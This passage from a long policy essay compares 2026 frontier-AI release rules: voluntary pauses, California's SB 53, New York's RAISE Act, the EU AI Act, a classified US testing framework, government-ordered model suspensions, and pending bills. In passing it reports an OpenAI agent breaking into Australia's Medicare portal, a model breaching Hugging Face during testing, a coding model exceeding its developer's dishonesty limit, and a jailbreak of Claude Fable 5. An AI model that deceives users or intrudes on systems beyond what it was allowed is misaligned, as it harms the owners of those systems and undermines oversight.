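This support is weaker evidence than it seems. A company that wants everyone to slow down has a reason to endorse a shared limit, but so does a company that hopes to continue while others stop. Even a company that would rather race may endorse a limit if it expects nobody will agree on the details.

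Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are more informative. OpenAI published its loss figures on 22 November although, as Pachocki acknowledged, this gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own, and Kaplan said he was responding in kind. So at least one rival chose to match OpenAI's openness. But a company gives up much less by publishing a graph than by forgoing a model, and publishing also carries a danger if Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right that teams take more risks when they know how close the others are. A shared limit would still need such disclosure, because companies won't trust a limit they can't check.

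The events of the autumn make Karnofsky's claim less accurate for Anthropic's closest competitor, OpenAI, which has said it wants shared limits and reports a costly pause of its own. They do not refute the claim, because it was about companies that would exploit a pause, and one such company is enough to undermine an agreement. In the illustration, two developers that both pause have a total risk of 1 per cent. A third developer that stays outside the agreement, with a risk of 5 per cent, raises the total to 5.9 per cent.

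Some of the developers most likely to stay out of a joint slowdown are in China. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers, which is why he calls for cooperation but also supports tighter controls on exports to China. If that estimate is right, US companies could slow down together for some months without losing their lead. A longer slowdown would face the objection that Anthropic raised against pausing alone, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

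## What laws and governments require before release

A law can restrain developers that would ignore a voluntary slowdown, as long as they do business where it applies. A law can also take the decision to release a model away from the company that would profit from it, but lawmakers have mostly not done this. They have required developers to write and publish safety rules, but let them judge their own models. The US government has gone further twice, delaying models from Anthropic and OpenAI without a law written for the purpose.

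California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act | US Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Which models?** | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Much the same as California | General-purpose models with "systemic risk": normally those above 10²⁵ operations, plus any the European Commission designates | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
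| **What must happen before release?** | The developer publishes a safety framework and, by the day of release, a report on the model | Much the same as California | The developer notifies the Commission, tests the model, reduces its risks and secures it | Nothing compulsory; the developer may give the government up to 30 days' access |
| **Who checks?** | The attorney general enforces the law, without routine testing | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office | The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, and several agencies review them |
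| **Who can stop a release?** | Nobody under this law | Nobody under this law | The Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Nobody under this order |
| **What does a breach cost?** | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeated violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nothing |

### State laws without a gate

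SB 53 covers the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law requires a developer of a covered model to publish a safety report by the time it launches the model, whereas xAI published its report on Grok 4 weeks after launch. The largest developers must also summarise their risk assessments in the report and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so the law covers some risks that arise before release.

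Lawmakers in both states tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law.

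The states' computing threshold may also be too high, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, according to Faisal. Some of those models may still qualify as frontier models in California, which counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. But if Faisal's figure already includes that work, most of them are not frontier models under California's law. The EU's threshold is ten times lower.

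### The EU's powers, and two governments without a law

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. A model can meet the threshold during training, so the Commission may hear about it well before release. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing the model. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

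The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a capability gate. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they set in advance. They normally give the AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it then has to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

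The EU's maximum penalty is much larger than California's. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum of $600 million equals about 11 days. A large company could treat California's penalty as a minor expense, though it might still fear the publicity or the penalties for a series of violations.

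Britain said in 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. Its AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation to test models before release, and companies can withdraw that cooperation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Australia's government has proposed tougher rules since an OpenAI agent broke into the country's Medicare portal.

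### When a company may rewrite the rule it must obey

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty for as long as it stays in the framework. The developer can make a material change without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law sets no minimum level of safety that the new version must meet.

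xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, came four months before the law took effect. If a company did the same today with a covered model, California could seek a penalty. The company could avoid one by first exempting coding models from the limit and then publishing its reasons within 30 days. The public would face exactly the same model in both cases.

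The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague promises. A prosecutor can easily show that a company exceeded a numerical limit, but would struggle to show that it broke a promise to pause "when necessary". SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI, in a dispute with critics over GPT-5.3-Codex, called its own framework ambiguous. If a court found both sides' readings reasonable, the ambiguity would help the company that wrote the framework.

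A company can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the legal document. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53, so it could revise its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 without changing the document that the state enforces. Still, the law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it requires a company that weakens its framework to do so publicly, whereas before 2026 a company could make such a change without announcing it.

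The AI Act handles the problem better because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk regardless of what is in their own frameworks. If a company loosened its framework until it no longer controlled a serious risk, the Commission could act even if the company had complied with the new version. The Commission would have to show that the risk was serious, and its staff would need enough expertise to challenge the company's tests. A simpler remedy, for a state that did not want to write technical standards, would be to require an outside body to approve any change that loosened a framework.

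### Classified tests and a secret framework

In the United States, federal policy is stricter in practice than on paper. The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. Because the partners get access after the government does, the public may wait longer than 30 days.

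The order's test does not cover biological weapons or automated AI research. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could also decline to take part, the government could define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days could be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would also give attackers a new target.

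The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the standards while government agencies keep the final decision. The NSA has no financial interest in the result, but it can still write a poor test, and secrecy makes the error harder to find.

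The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, according to an official who did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, the date of CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

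Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Officials from several offices review each model. During the 30 days, the company stores the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it.

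Those restrictions would briefly limit the internal use that most pre-release testing leaves unchecked. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. By then, employees might have been using a model for weeks, as Anthropic's staff had with Claude Mythos Preview. Officials had to choose between testing early and waiting for a more accurate picture of the finished product.

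The framework also excludes open models. An industry adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says it was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, because it relies on companies that want the US government's goodwill. That explains why the framework can't reach Chinese developers, but not why it leaves out American developers that publish their weights, even though nobody can reverse those releases.

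### The releases that the government held up

The government first intervened outside the order's testing process. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

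Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5 that consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other companies' models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases.

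That argument is strong if Anthropic described the evidence correctly, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. But the government has not published its reasons, so outsiders have heard only Anthropic's side. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026). The company began restoring access the next day, after customers had been without the models for almost three weeks.

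Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to particular buyers in China, but before the directive it had never used one to cut off every foreign national in the world from a commercial AI model.

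Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the "long-term default".

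CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, then tested GPT-5.6, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Altman later said that OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with officials, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the planned date of 26 June.

The government has delayed one release and temporarily withdrawn two models that were already public. Both interventions came before the August framework existed, and neither became a permanent ban. By contrast, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes Anthropic's postponement of its next model until at least January as the company's own decision.

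### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. He lists basic facts that outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. He gives the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress.

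Conner accepts that no single step created a licence. But officials decided what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. OpenAI had also just seen the government force a rival's best models off the market, which made a government request hard to refuse. He adds that without public rules, an administration could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own, or give one political party early access before an election.

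The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but people on the right have reached a similar conclusion. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had really created an involuntary preapproval system, and cited the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The White House disagrees. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), adding that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official cited the order's licensing clause, which says only that the section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licensing system. The clause does not stop officials from using other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later. Just Security argued in a separate article that courts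 would quickly strike down a permit system with no basis in statute.

Conner's description fits what happened in June and July, though nobody knows what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused. But the arrangement lacks much of what makes licensing useful. A licensing authority normally publishes its criteria, explains its decisions and allows appeals. Companies that hold back because of a known rule can also expect their rivals to face it, but a private negotiation gives them no such assurance.

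Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. On the day it lost access to its own models, Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again.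 An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

These four layers address real weaknesses, including the poor provision for internal audits that SaferAI found in many frameworks. They also apply to training. But none specifies a capability at which a company must stop, so a company could release a model after a failed audit without breaking the accord's terms on auditing.

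The accord carries no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord's text allows that laws or regulations might eventually follow.

### Bills that would let the government say no

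Congress has not passed those laws. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would also override state AI laws. California, New York and Illinois all have laws on frontier AI, so companies would trade several sets of disclosure rules for one federal system with more power over releases. The talks had stalled by the day of the accord, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election.

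Two other attempts failed on the Senate floor. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported on 17 September that Republican senator John Kennedy had sought unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, for his AI Emergency Button Act. In the week of the accord, a Republican objection also stopped Democratic senator Mark Warner's bill for mandatory reviews. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he will continue to push for it. These defeats show that the bills had determined opponents, but not how a majority would have voted.

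Anthropic had been circulating its own draft AI safety bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

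Requiring the government to prove its case in court would have protected Anthropic from an order like the one it received in June. The requirement would also make it very difficult to block a release in what Karnofsky called the grey zone, where the evidence is uncertain, because the government would bear the burden of proof. By November, Amodei was asking for more, including power for the government to block training.

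Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. Like any early threshold, a list of precursors may be broad enough to ban useful models or too narrow to cover a dangerous one. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

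### How far drug approval is a useful model

In May, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested safety reviews for AI like those the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for drugs. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that colleagues had to walk back the idea of an "FDA for AI". The FDA must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. The company has to show, usually through controlled trials, that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company cannot sell the drug.

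A system like the FDA's reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's leaked draft. If a developer can't show that its model is safe, and the government can't show that the model is about to cause a catastrophe, the developer could still release it under the draft. The FDA-like system would require the developer to wait until it had better evidence or stronger safeguards.

Executive Order 14409 is closer to an earlier stage of drug regulation, the review before human trials. A company submits its plans to the FDA and normally waits 30 days before first testing a new drug on people. During that time, the agency can impose a clinical hold, which blocks the trial until the company fixes the problem. Otherwise, the trial can start. The order also gives officials 30 days, but no power to impose a hold.

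The comparison with drug approval is weaker here because an AI model is harder to define than a drug. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, and a company that changes it substantially needs further approval. Developers continually update their models, and customers connect them to new tools and use them for tasks that nobody tested. A regulator could approve one version for specific uses, but would then have to decide which of many small changes required a new review.

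An AI catastrophe could be too rare for any trial of ordinary users to reveal. Drug trials also miss rare side effects, but doctors can report those after approval, and the FDA can act before the drug has harmed most of its users. A single successful attack with a biological weapon might do most of its harm before regulators could act.

A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as the breach of Hugging Face showed. METR's comparison with dangerous pathogens therefore fits the testing stage better than a comparison with drugs, which pose little danger to the public while they stay in the laboratory.

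Time is another difficulty. The FDA aims to review a standard new drug application in about ten months. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a review that long would outlast the whole safety buffer in Anthropic's first policy. A regulator that took ten months to review each AI model would often be judging one that its developer had already replaced internally. The regulator could work faster by placing its own testers inside the company during training, but they would need the authority to stop the training if they found something dangerous.
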